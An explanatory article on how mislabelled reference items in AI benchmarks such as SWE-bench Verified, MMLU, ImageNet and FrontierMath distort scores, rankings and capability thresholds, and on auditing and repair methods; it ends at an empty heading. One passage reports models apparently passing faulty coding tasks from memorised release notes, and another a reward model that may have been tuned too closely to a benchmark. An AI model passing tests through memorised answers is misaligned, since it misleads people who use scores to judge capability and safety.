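# How to Revise AI Benchmarks and Capability Thresholds When Reference Items Turn Out to Be Mislabelled

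## What a benchmark's reference items do, and how a wrong label spreads

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a method for grading the answers, that researchers use to compare AI models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems, each with a stored numerical answer. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 repair tasks from open-source software, and a model passes a task when its code change passes hidden tests. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and other people use them to choose models, follow progress and, in some cases, judge whether a model is dangerous.

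Some of the stored answers are wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) estimated that 6.49% of questions were faulty in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of tasks are faulty in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer programming benchmark. A faulty question can do much more harm than one lost mark, because people base other measurements on it.

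### Items, scales and thresholds

An item is one question or task in a benchmark, together with whatever graders use to mark it. Graders compare each response with the item's answer key, which is a stored answer, a target state or, for a programming task, a suite of test programs.

Many items together make a scale. The plainest scale is the percentage of items that a model gets right, but 70% on a hard test and 70% on an easy one mean different things. For comparisons across tests, analysts can turn to item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model of ability θ answers an item of difficulty b correctly is

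P = 1 / (1 + exp(b − θ))

so that a model has an even chance on an item whose difficulty equals its ability. Only the difference between θ and b enters the formula. One can therefore add any number to all the abilities and all the difficulties without changing a single prediction, and somebody has to fix the zero. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, who fitted a fuller version to 114 AI models, did so by pulling the models' average ability to zero and its standard deviation to one. Another device is the anchor item, an item whose recorded difficulty or label analysts hold fixed so that results from different tests or dates share one scale. A mistake in an anchor shifts every model that they place with its help.

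A threshold marks a point on a scale. In testing, a cut score is the lowest score that puts a test-taker in a given category, such as "pass". A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or other duties under a developer's policy or a law. Benchmark items contribute to judgements about whether a model has reached such a level. According to OpenAI, evaluation results inform its decisions under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* and *Claude Sonnet 4.6 system card*, which describe each model's tests and risks, both include a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified among their evaluations for autonomous AI research. Both also use several other tests, so the threshold does not depend on this benchmark alone.

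A hypothetical example shows how wrong labels can affect a threshold decision. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of equal difficulty, set at zero, and a model answers 90 of them correctly. Its ability is ln(90/10), or 2.20, which is above the developer's threshold of 2.0, equivalent to 88 correct answers. Now suppose that ten of the answer keys are wrong and that the model is as good on those items as on the rest. It earns 81 marks on the 90 correctly keyed items and none on the other ten, so its measured ability falls to ln(81/19), or 1.45. The model is now below the threshold, although it hasn't changed. If the developer may omit safeguards for a model that scores under 2.0, the ten wrong keys would allow it to omit them for this one.

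Real scales can stretch even more near the top. A commenter in the online discussion *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* converted SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. A rise from 80.8% to 93.9% moved the estimate from 6 hours to 34.4 hours. The commenter had held the method back because, without knowing the benchmark's highest possible score, "the derived time horizons could really be anything". The calculation is informal, but anyone who converts scores near an unknown ceiling faces this problem.

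### Kinds of fault

Seven kinds of fault can make an item mislabelled. The first three examples come from *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025).

- The key is wrong. An arithmetic problem in the SVAMP set begins with 14 bags of cookies and ends by asking for the number of bags. The stored answer is 2.
- The question is ambiguous or contradicts itself. A GSM8K problem has ten cattle stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next.
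- No answer is correct. An MMLU question about a curve lacks the equations of the curve.
- The grader rejects correct work. One case in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) is a task whose tests import a function under a particular name. The task description never mentions that name, so a sound repair fails unless it happens to use it.
- The grader accepts wrong work. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete repair passes. Engineers who reviewed the set for OpenAI found this to be the main problem in 9.4% of its tasks, while a review led by AI agents arrived at 4.1%.
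- The difficulty or human-time label is wrong. The difficulty values in *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of bug-finding, come from a panel of three models by a single company, and its authors plan to recompute them with a wider panel. On a time-based scale, a task that takes an expert one hour but carries a label of eight earns a model credit for far too long a task.
- The item is in the wrong category. An easy task in a "hard subset" leaves the total score alone and distorts the subset's score, which matters if the threshold refers to the subset.

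Auditors classify these faults differently. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, sort the faults of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, into 19 categories. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) treats a definition limited to ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys as narrow.

Any single error rate for a benchmark is an estimate that depends a good deal on how an error is defined. For ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues first confirmed errors in about 6% of the validation images. They raised the estimate to nearly 20% after experts checked a sample of images that their software had not flagged, and this figure includes photographs that show several valid objects. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts such photographs as correctly labelled and gets 11.1% from one full human relabelling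 and 15.7% from another. The two relabellings agree on only 86% of the images about whether the original label is right.

### The score formula and its ceiling

Let *e* be the share of wrongly keyed items in a benchmark, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* the rate at which its answers match the wrong keys on the rest. Out of N items, the model earns a(1 − e)N marks on the sound ones and meN marks on the others. Dividing the sum by N gives

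observed score = (1 − e)·a + e·m

Northcutt and colleagues use the same kind of weighted sum for a test set that they split into sound and mislabelled parts.

With e = 0.10 and a = 0.90, the first term is 0.81. The second is between 0 and 0.10, so a model that is right 90% of the time will score between 81% and 91%, depending on how often its answers match the wrong labels. In most cases they seldom match. If each item has four options, the wrong labels are random and the model's errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, then m = (1 − a)/3, or 0.033, and the score is 81.3%.

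The gap between accuracy and observed score is e·(a − m), and it widens as models improve. For e = 0.10 and four options:

| Accuracy on sound items | Match with wrong keys | Observed score | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (pure guessing) | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 46.7% | 3.3 |
| 70% | 10.0% | 64.0% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 3.3% | 81.3% | 8.7 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 90.0% | 10.0 |

Wrong labels don't lower the expected score of a model that guesses at random, because a guess is as likely to match a wrong label as a right one. A model that is always right never matches a wrong label, so it scores 1 − e, where e is the share of labels that are wrong. Just below that score, real improvement is hard to see. If 10% of labels are wrong, a model that goes from 98% to 99% true accuracy makes half as many mistakes, but its observed failure rate falls only from about 11.8% to 10.9%.

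The ceiling matters when models score close to it. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting when someone on the telephone has finished speaking, estimates its label accuracy at 97.1% and notes that a score much above this would mean agreement with the labellers' errors. Its best model reaches 86.13%, so label quality is not what limits it. The paper also warns that the estimate extrapolates from 197 clips scored by one listener.

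Models have scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its faulty tasks should allow. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently. They found material faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks, which is 16.4% of the full 500. If the other tasks are sound and nobody can pass the faulty ones, the maximum score is 83.6%. To score 93.9%, a model would have to pass at least 63% of the faulty tasks, even if it passed all the others. One explanation is that models pass some faulty tasks from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled the software's release notes, which describe a parameter that the tests require but the task description omits. However, the auditors' category was "extremely difficult or impossible", so a model may have passed some of these tasks by fair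 inference.

The same arithmetic applies to SWE-Bench Pro. If all its broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 70%, but the top score is 80.3%. Tests that accept incomplete work probably account for part of the difference.

People who know that a benchmark has a ceiling are also tempted to blame every remaining failure on faulty items. Researchers have tended to retire a test as "saturated" once models reach 90 or 95%. Vendrow and colleagues checked the failures by hand and found that faulty items explained 77% of model errors on SVAMP, 48% on GSM8K and only 5% on MMLU's high-school mathematics, while the rest were real mistakes on easy questions.

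### Random errors and errors that favour some models

If the wrong keys are random, *m* is low and similar for models of similar strength. Their scores drop and move closer together, but their ranking mostly stays the same. The ranking can change when *m* differs between models. Suppose one model beats another by a single point on sound items. With e = 0.10, the weaker model scores higher overall if it matches the wrong keys more than 9 points more often than the stronger one. With e = 0.03, it would need a margin of 32 points.

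Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 image classifiers and found that correcting ImageNet's labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged. On the mislabelled images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They suggest that mislabelling follows patterns (a tiger is more likely to be labelled "cheetah" than "CD player") and that large networks learn these patterns along with everything else. Correctable errors make up only 2.9% of ImageNet, so they have little effect on the overall ranking. If they made up about 9%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

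Land and Bikel found a more extreme case among reward models, which are models that score the answers of other models. One reward model agreed with apparently wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. With e = 0.10 and equal accuracy on sound items, the formula gives that model a score 4 points higher. The model may have seen the benchmark's data in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but we can't tell which from the responses alone.

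The effect looks smaller for ordinary chatbots on multiple-choice tests. In *BenchMarker* (2026), dropping badly written questions moved ten models by at most two places in the rankings, though dropping questions at random moved them less. A shift of two places can still change which model comes first when scores are close. On RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) attributes changes of several points to each defect it measured, while successive generations of a leading model differ by only 0.19 to 0.82 points.

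### Why nobody can simply swap the key

Correcting a wrong key in one benchmark does not correct copies of it in others, and by the time maintainers find the error, such copies usually exist. Land and Bikel traced reasoning errors from GSM8K into later benchmarks whose builders had reused its questions, sometimes in many generated variants.

Reuse can also concentrate the errors. Builders who want a harder test often keep only the items that current models fail, and models keep failing items whose key is wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and found wrong labels on 61% of the images that every classifier missed, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) estimates that benchmarks derived from ImageNet have error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's. Careful selection seems to help. After filtering for images that models failed, ImageNet-A's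 builders had people pick out the clear ones. Guo estimates its error rate at 10%, no higher than ImageNet's, but that estimate relies on a single annotator's labels.

Revising a benchmark also makes old results hard to compare with new ones. When Zhai and colleagues revised Humanity's Last Exam, the average accuracy of eight models rose by 7 to 10 points. Comparing a new model's score on the revised exam with an older model's score on the original would therefore overstate progress. Scores under one benchmark name may already be based on different items. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists 484 tasks for its own runs, 477 for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers cannot correct an old score by applying a fixed adjustment, at least when a benchmark has several defects. On RVL-CDIP, correcting the labels raises measured accuracy and removing duplicate pages lowers it, but the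 effects are not additive, so the auditors had to measure again with all the repairs in place.

Re-anchoring means revising the reference items and recomputing every score, scale or threshold that depends on them. Decisions based on these are the hardest to revise, because people have already acted on them. In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to drop SWE-bench Verified and report SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew that advice after auditing SWE-Bench Pro. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the whole set, which found that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Its author had reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainers and received no reply.

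## Finding mislabelled items without biasing the correction

Maintainers audit a benchmark to find faulty items to repair and to estimate how many there are in total. Methods that find many faults with little work tend to give poor estimates, because they search where faults are common. They can also bias the corrected scores, usually upwards.

### Expert review of a random sample

The simplest method is to draw items at random and have experts solve them from scratch. If they check 100 items and find 10 faulty, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 5.5% to 17.4%. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks, so if they check 400 items and find 40 faulty, it runs from 7.4% to 13.3%.

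A random sample can turn up any fault an expert can recognise, including wrong keys that every model happens to match. But it's a slow way to build a repair list. If 3% of items are faulty, experts read about 33 items for each fault they find, and the faults outside the sample remain uncorrected.

The interval also covers only the luck of the draw. Reviewers make mistakes too, and an auditor can measure these by mixing in items whose status is already known. Guo did this with a volunteer who labelled images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of pictures that one classifier misread in all 324 zoomed crops. The volunteer missed 4 of 14 labels known to be wrong and raised no false alarms. The usual correction is

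true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The volunteer judged 41% of labels wrong in the non-ImageNet part of the benchmark. Dividing by the detection rate of 10/14 gives 57%, with an interval from 40% to 90%. The interval is very wide because the detection rate is estimated from only 14 test cases.

Undecided items add more uncertainty. Guo's estimate of 10% for ImageNet-A excludes the 60 of 200 images that the volunteer could not settle. The share for all 200 could be from 7% to 37%, depending on what one assumes about the 60.

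### Reviewing only the failures

In a failure-screened review, people check only the items that models got wrong, as OpenAI did in its audit of SWE-bench Verified. This approach is appealing because faults are concentrated among the failures.

A review of a model's failures can't find a wrong answer key that the model matched. The median ImageNet classifier in Guo's study failed only 53% of the wrongly labelled images, so a reviewer who checked all its failures would miss the other 47%. The reviewer would also miss graders that accept incomplete work, because that work is recorded as a pass.

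The fault rate among failures also can't be used as the fault rate for the whole benchmark. Dividing the number of faults found by the total number of items gives a lower limit, provided the reviewers are right about the faults. To get a better estimate, Guo modelled how the share of faulty items rises as a screen gets stricter. With 50,000 ImageNet images and 66 classifiers as filters, the share of wrong labels rose by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of surviving images halved. The fitted curve was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points for two families of classifiers that Guo had left out of the fit. It did worse on a newly collected set of images, where it predicted 46% wrong labels among the images that all 66 classifiers failed, but human relabelling found 67%. Guo therefore advises benchmark builders to recalibrate the curve on a labelled sample of survivors from their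 own data.

A small example shows the effect on scores. A benchmark has 100 items, 10 of them wrongly keyed. The model's answers are actually correct on 80 items, of which 72 are correctly keyed and 8 are wrongly keyed. On the other two wrongly keyed items, the model gives the same wrong answer that is in the key.

| Items | Number | Original marks | Marks after checking failures | Marks after checking everything |
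|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound key, model right | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Sound key, model wrong | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong key, model right | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong key, model matches it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 82 | 80 |

The original score is 6 points too low. A review of the 26 failures restores the 8 marks that the model deserved but leaves it the 2 that it didn't, so the score ends up 2 points too high. In the notation of the score formula, where *a* is the model's true accuracy (the same on sound and wrongly keyed items), *e* the share of wrong keys and *m* the rate at which the model matches them,

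score after checking failures = a + e·m

The excess, e·m, is never negative. It is small when wrong keys are random and the model is accurate. With four options, 10% wrong keys and 90% accuracy, it is 0.3 points. With the same share of wrong keys, it would be 7.8 points for a model that matched 78% of them, as one reward model did on the items that Land and Bikel flagged.

Selective correction can distort comparisons between models more than single scores. Suppose a second model is also truly right on 80 items, including the two on which the first model matched the wrong key. If maintainers correct only the eight keys that the first model's failures exposed, the second model still loses marks on those two items and scores 78. Two equally good models are now 4 points apart because the maintainers used one of them to choose which keys to check.

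Guo's re-scoring of ImageNet-Hard shows how large the bias is in real data. About half of that benchmark comes from ImageNet, so people had already relabelled those images. Lenient scoring kept each original label as a valid answer and added any other classes the relabellers had found in the image, so a model could gain marks but never lose any, as in a review of failures. The best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5%.

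Strict scoring accepted only the classes that the relabellers had found and excluded pictures that contained no ImageNet class. The same model's score went from 64.3% to 65.3%, and the 95% interval for the change (−0.2 to 2.2 points) includes zero. The model gained credit for 26% of the answers previously marked wrong (about 9 points) and lost credit for 13% of those previously marked right (about 8 points). Anyone who saw only the lenient figures would have concluded that wrong labels greatly understated the model's ability. The ranking changed little under strict scoring, by at most two places among the top ten.

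### The same mistake in medical testing

People who evaluate diagnostic tests call this practice discrepant analysis. It arose when laboratories compared DNA-based tests for infections such as chlamydia with the older method of growing the organism in culture. Culture misses some infections, so when the new test was positive and the culture negative, either could be wrong. Laboratories re-tested those samples by a third method and revised the result, but they did not re-test the samples on which both methods agreed.

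Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are infected. Culture detects 80 of them and never raises a false alarm. The new test detects 90% of infections, whether or not culture finds them, and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. The two methods then disagree on 44 patients:

- 8 infected patients whom only culture detects
- 18 infected patients whom only the new test detects
- 18 healthy patients whom the new test flags.

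Even a perfect third method won't find the two infected patients whom both tests missed, because the evaluators don't use it on them. The evaluators therefore count 98 infections, of which the new test found 90, and report its sensitivity (the share of infections that it detects) as 91.8% when the true figure is 90%. A useless test that gives a positive result at random half the time would also look better than it is, with a reported sensitivity of 55.6% instead of 50%.

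There is still a fair case for re-testing. Judged by culture alone, the new test clears only 96.1% of uninfected patients, because evaluators count the infections that culture missed as false positives. After re-testing, the figure is 98.0%, which is correct. Keeping a bad standard would understate the accuracy of a better test, just as keeping wrong answer keys understates the accuracy of a good model. But re-testing causes bias when it is done in only one direction, on samples that the new test helped to select. The bias gets worse if the third method tends to err on the same samples as the new test. For benchmarks, this could happen when an AI reviewer is closely related to a model under test.

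### Flags from the pattern of answers

When many models have been tested on a benchmark, auditors can use their answers to find suspicious items without reading the items themselves. The simplest method is to count how many models' answers differ from the key on each item. This count doesn't distinguish wrong keys from hard questions, since most models are marked wrong on both. An item is more likely to have a wrong key if the strong models are among those whose answers differ from it.

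Land and Bikel compared several such flags on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, which included multiple-choice versions of GSM8K and several tests in which the model picks the best of two or more responses. They ranked the items by each flag and checked how many of the top 200 were mislabelled. The share was 73.5% when they ranked items by disagreement among all 114 models, and 91.5% when they used only the ten strongest. Another flag is a weak or negative correlation between models' success on one item and their success on the rest, because models that do well elsewhere should also do well on a sound item. Of the top 200 items ranked by this flag, 88% were mislabelled.

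Their own method did best, with 95%. It starts from a fuller form of the item-response formula:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b)))

Here θ is again a model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The slope s sets how sharply the item separates weak models from strong ones, c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and d is the chance that a very strong model does. d should be close to 1 for a hard but sound item, because a strong enough model will get it right, and low for an item with a wrong key.

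The procedure has four steps:

1. Land and Bikel removed 1,822 items. On most of them every ordinary (non-reward) model had given the same answer, so the answers held no information about ability.
2. They estimated each model's ability from 16,300 items on which success went along with success elsewhere.
3. They held those abilities fixed and fitted each of the remaining 19,164 items twice, once with d set to 1 and once with d set to 0.
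4. They flagged an item if the second fit explained the answers better, which means that stronger models agreed with the key less often. This happened for 874 items.

They forced d to the two extremes because a free estimate can be misleading. One mislabelled item had an estimated d of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, but the answers to it fit a d of zero better.

The method wrongly flags a correct key when weak models answer almost at random and strong models all choose the same plausible wrong option. From the answers alone, this looks exactly like a wrong key, so Land and Bikel send flagged items to human review instead of relabelling them automatically. The method also misses items on which every model matches a wrong key, and no statistic based on right and wrong marks can detect these. Flags were more accurate with a larger panel of models. Of the top 100 flags, 97% were right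 with 57 models and 71% with seven.

Precision at the top of a list doesn't measure how many faults lie outside it. About 81% of the 874 flagged items, or some 710, were mislabelled or had no single best answer. Only 3% of the unflagged items were faulty, but there were nearly 18,300 unflagged items, so that adds about 550 more. The flags therefore caught a little over half of the faulty items. Counting only the confirmed flags would give an error rate of 3.7%, while the two groups together imply 6.6%. These figures depend on an AI model, GPT-5.4, which judged the labels after reading other models' arguments. When Land and Bikel read the top flags themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended the answer key on questions that were matters of opinion.

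Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs*, the data release for the paper on benchmark bugs, covers older and more familiar tests. It records which of 21,905 questions each of 180 models answered correctly, in about a dozen benchmarks including GSM8K, parts of MMLU and the medical exam MedQA. The paper's framework uses measurement theory to find suspicious questions in such records, and experts then check them for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading faults. The strongest model in the release, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averages 83%. Since strong models' answers provide most of the evidence about which questions are faulty, adding current models' answers should help auditors flag those questions more accurately.

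### AI review followed by human judgement

An AI reviewer can also read the item itself, work out its own answer, compare it with the key and explain any difference. A person then decides which answer is right. This can expose faults that are hard to identify from answer statistics, such as a question that lacks a necessary assumption. It also makes very hard items practical to check, because the person only has to examine a specific objection.

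Human reviewers can remove the AI reviewer's false alarms but can't recover the faults it missed, so its recall (the share of faulty items that it flags) limits how many faults the procedure can find. Guo measured recall for two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as flagged only if both rejected it. On ImageNet pictures that classifiers tend to get wrong, the pair caught 68% of the wrong labels, and 86% of their flags were correct. On random pictures, they caught 47%, and 68% of their flags were correct.

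If an auditor knows the precision (the share of flags that are correct) and the recall on the same kind of item, the error rate follows:

error rate = share flagged × precision / recall

The judges flagged 17% of the ImageNet pictures in ImageNet-Hard, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.40. The formula gives 32%, which agrees with the human relabelling. An auditor would get the interval by resampling both the flagged share and the items used to measure precision and recall.

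The method fails when the judges are calibrated on different items from the ones they check. The judges flagged 4.0% of a sample from ImageNet-A. Adjusting this figure with their error rates on ImageNet pictures gives an estimate that between 0% and 3% of the labels are wrong, but the human volunteer found 10% wrong. The two judges had jointly caught only one of the roughly 14 wrong labels the volunteer found.

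### Sampling what nobody flagged

The remedy is to also review a random sample of unflagged items, including items that models passed. Suppose the small example had 1,000 items, of which the model passes 740 and fails 260. Reviewers check all the failures and find 80 wrong keys. They also check a random sample of 185 passes and find 5 more.

Five wrong keys in 185 sampled passes is 2.7%, or about 20 of the 740 passes. The estimated total is 100 wrong keys, or 10% of the benchmark. The corrected score is 740 + 80 − 20 = 800 marks, or 80%. An exact 95% interval for the error rate among passes runs from 0.9% to 6.2%, or 7 to 46 wrong keys. This puts the error rate for the whole benchmark between 8.7% and 12.6% and the true score between 77.4% and 81.3%. The reviewers have read 445 items instead of 1,000.

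The same calculation works for any kind of flag. Reviewers check all or a random sample of the flagged items, and a random sample of the rest. They multiply the fault rate in each group by the number of items in that group, then add the results to estimate the total number of faulty items. If they find no faults in a sample of *n* unflagged items, the fault rate in that group could still be as high as about 3/n. For a sample of 185, that is 1.6%, or 12 items out of 740.

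Reviewers should not see the models' answers until they have settled on their own, because an expert who reads a fluent solution to a hard problem may accept it too easily. They also shouldn't know which items were flagged, because they may look harder for faults in those items. Shuffling flagged and unflagged items together helps with this. The size of these effects probably varies. When Guo hid the model-suggested answers from AI judges, the judges' precision and recall hardly changed, but this did not test how people behave.

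### FrontierMath

The research organisation Epoch AI made a large correction of this kind to FrontierMath, its set of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is at research level. A typical problem takes a specialist hours and the hardest take days, so the answers are slow to check. Models submit a short Python function, and the grader runs it and compares its output with the answer key.

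When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, it estimated that only 7% of problems had a fatal ambiguity, a wrong key or a faulty grading script. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* repeated that figure, reported known but uncorrected errors in 2% of problems, and assumed a 10% error rate to be safe. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a full human review.

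Version 2 followed on 12 June. These are the counts in the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), with the faulty share worked out from them:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Left in version 2 | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final rate is six times the original estimate and about 30 problems higher than the share flagged in May. The AI reviewers may have raised more flags after the notice, or people may have found faults in problems that the AI had passed. The changelog gives only totals, so a reader can't tell which.

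The low estimates affected what people concluded about AI. In the October 2025 article, Epoch AI pooled the runs of many models and found that 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, or 57%, had been solved in at least one run. It guessed that further runs would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But version 2 implies that 128 of the 300 original problems were faulty. Ten of the 300 were public, so the private set contained between 162 and 172 sound problems, about as many as models had already solved. Some of the 165 may have been faulty problems that a model solved anyway, for example by guessing what an ambiguous statement meant. Even so, wrong keys could explain most of the plateau that looked like a limit on mathematical ability.

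Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models after the correction and rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 scored highest on version 2, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison reports that in October 2025 the best single run on Tiers 1 to 3 had reached 29%, and GPT-5 Pro had solved six Tier 4 problems, or 13%. Because these are different models, the increase reflects both the correction and several months of real progress.

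Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's article that combines numbers from several publications, is a weaker source, but it gives before-and-after figures for a single model. It reports that GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on the old Tier 4 and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes most of the rise to the corrections. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives about 75% for the new score.

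A rough calculation can show how much of that rise the repairs would explain. GPT-5.5's old score equals 17 of the 48 private problems. If the two public problems were sound, 19 of the 48 were faulty and 29 were sound. If GPT-5.5 also failed every faulty problem, it solved 17 of the 29 sound ones, or 59%, and should score about the same on a corrected benchmark of similar difficulty. Its reported score is higher, at 72.5%. The repaired problems may have been easier than the rest, or the two runs may have used different settings, and with so few problems, much of the gap could be due to chance. The same calculation for Google's AI co-mathematician, which went from 48% to 75.6%, gives 79%, so the repairs would be enough to explain its rise. That comparison is also loose, because its earlier run had no limit on computing.

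Similar rankings are also less reassuring on Tier 4 than on the larger set, because moderate changes in the order would be hard to detect. Each of Tier 4's 41 private problems is worth 2.4 points, and Digital Applied quotes margins of error of about 5 to 8 points for the leading models.

Epoch AI's notice does not name the AI models that assisted the review. The blogger abvx writes in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* that GPT-5.5 "reportedly" helped find many of the errors, but cites no source. If so, one of the ranked models helped choose which keys people checked, which is how the 4-point gap arose in the small example. The bias is probably slight here because most answers are large integers or complicated expressions. A model that gets an item wrong will hardly ever give the same wrong answer as the key, so e·m is close to zero. A model that had memorised the keys would be an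 exception.

Ownership matters because of that possibility. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 problems in the original set. OpenAI has all the statements, and all the solutions except those to 50 problems, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. In Tier 4, OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems, and Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Under the agreement for the original set, Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the questions and answers to anyone else. Outside experts would therefore need OpenAI's consent to check a random sample of the corrected keys in that set.

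## Options for repairing or removing a faulty item

Once reviewers agree that an item is faulty, the benchmark's maintainers can correct the answer key, accept more than one answer, rewrite the question, delete the item, give every model credit for it, or retire the whole benchmark. The choice affects the scores and sometimes the ranking, so two teams that find the same faults can publish different results.

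### What each option does to a test

| Option | Mean score | Difficulty mix | Topics covered | Number of items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the key | Usually rises, but falls for a model that matched the wrong key | The item counts at its true difficulty | Same | Same |
| Accept several answers | Rises or stays the same | The item gets easier | Same | Same |
| Rewrite the question | Can go either way | May change | Same, if the new question tests the same skill | Same |
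| Delete the item | Usually rises | Depends on the items that remain | Shrinks most in subjects with many faults | Falls |
| Credit everyone | Rises or stays the same | The item becomes a free mark | The item no longer tests its topic | Same on paper, fewer in effect |
| Retire the benchmark | No new scores | Depends on the replacement | Depends on the replacement | None until a replacement exists |

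The available repairs depend on the fault. Maintainers can correct an answer key only if the question has a right answer that someone can establish. If two answers are defensible, maintainers can accept both, although in a four-option question this raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 50%. A question that lacks necessary information must be rewritten or removed.

Deleting faulty items is quick but makes scores less precise. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had 19 faulty problems out of 50. If Epoch AI had deleted all 19, the margin of error around a given score would have grown by about 27%. It instead repaired 12 of them and kept 43 problems in total, which limited the increase to about 8%. Giving every model credit for the faulty problems would have been worse, because a model that solved nothing would have scored 38%.

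### Ten items and two models

Suppose a benchmark has ten items, and the answer key is wrong for two of them. Model A correctly answers five of the eight sound items and both of the mislabelled ones. Model B correctly answers six of the sound items but gets both mislabelled ones wrong, and on one of these its answer matches the key.

| Treatment of the two faulty items | Model A | Model B | Higher score |
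|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the keys alone | 5/10 = 50% | 7/10 = 70% | B |
| Correct the keys | 7/10 = 70% | 6/10 = 60% | A |
| Accept the old and the correct answers | 7/10 = 70% | 7/10 = 70% | Tie |
| Delete the items | 5/8 = 62.5% | 6/8 = 75% | B |
| Credit everyone | 7/10 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% | B |

Model A answered more of the ten questions correctly. Deletion puts B first because it discards two items that A got right and B got wrong.

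If B leads on the sound items, deleting the faulty ones ranks B first. Correcting the keys instead ranks A first if A's lead on the repaired items, times *e*, is larger than B's lead on the sound items, times 1 − *e*, where *e* is again the share of faulty items. In the example, A's 100-point lead times 0.2 is 20, and B's 12.5-point lead times 0.8 is 10, so A ranks first. If 6.49% of items are faulty, as in MMLU, A's lead on the repaired items must be more than 14 times B's lead on the rest. At 42%, as in FrontierMath, 1.4 times is enough. The choice between deletion and repair therefore matters most for benchmarks with the largest share of faulty items, especially if the faults are concentrated in one subject or among the hardest questions.

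Deleting a faulty item and giving every model credit for it always produce the same ranking, since neither depends on how the models answered it, but the individual scores can differ. Guidance for instructors from UNT Health Science Center gives the example of a ten-question quiz on which Babak misses only the first question and Chanda misses only the second, so both score 90%. If the first question turns out to be faulty, Babak's score rises to 100% either way. Chanda's stays at 90% if everyone gets credit, but falls to eight out of nine, or 89%, if the question is deleted.

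The pass mark may also need to change. VU Amsterdam tells its examiners to set a new one if they remove questions, but lets them keep the old one if they give every student credit for the faulty questions.

### Miskeyed questions on the PSAT and SAT

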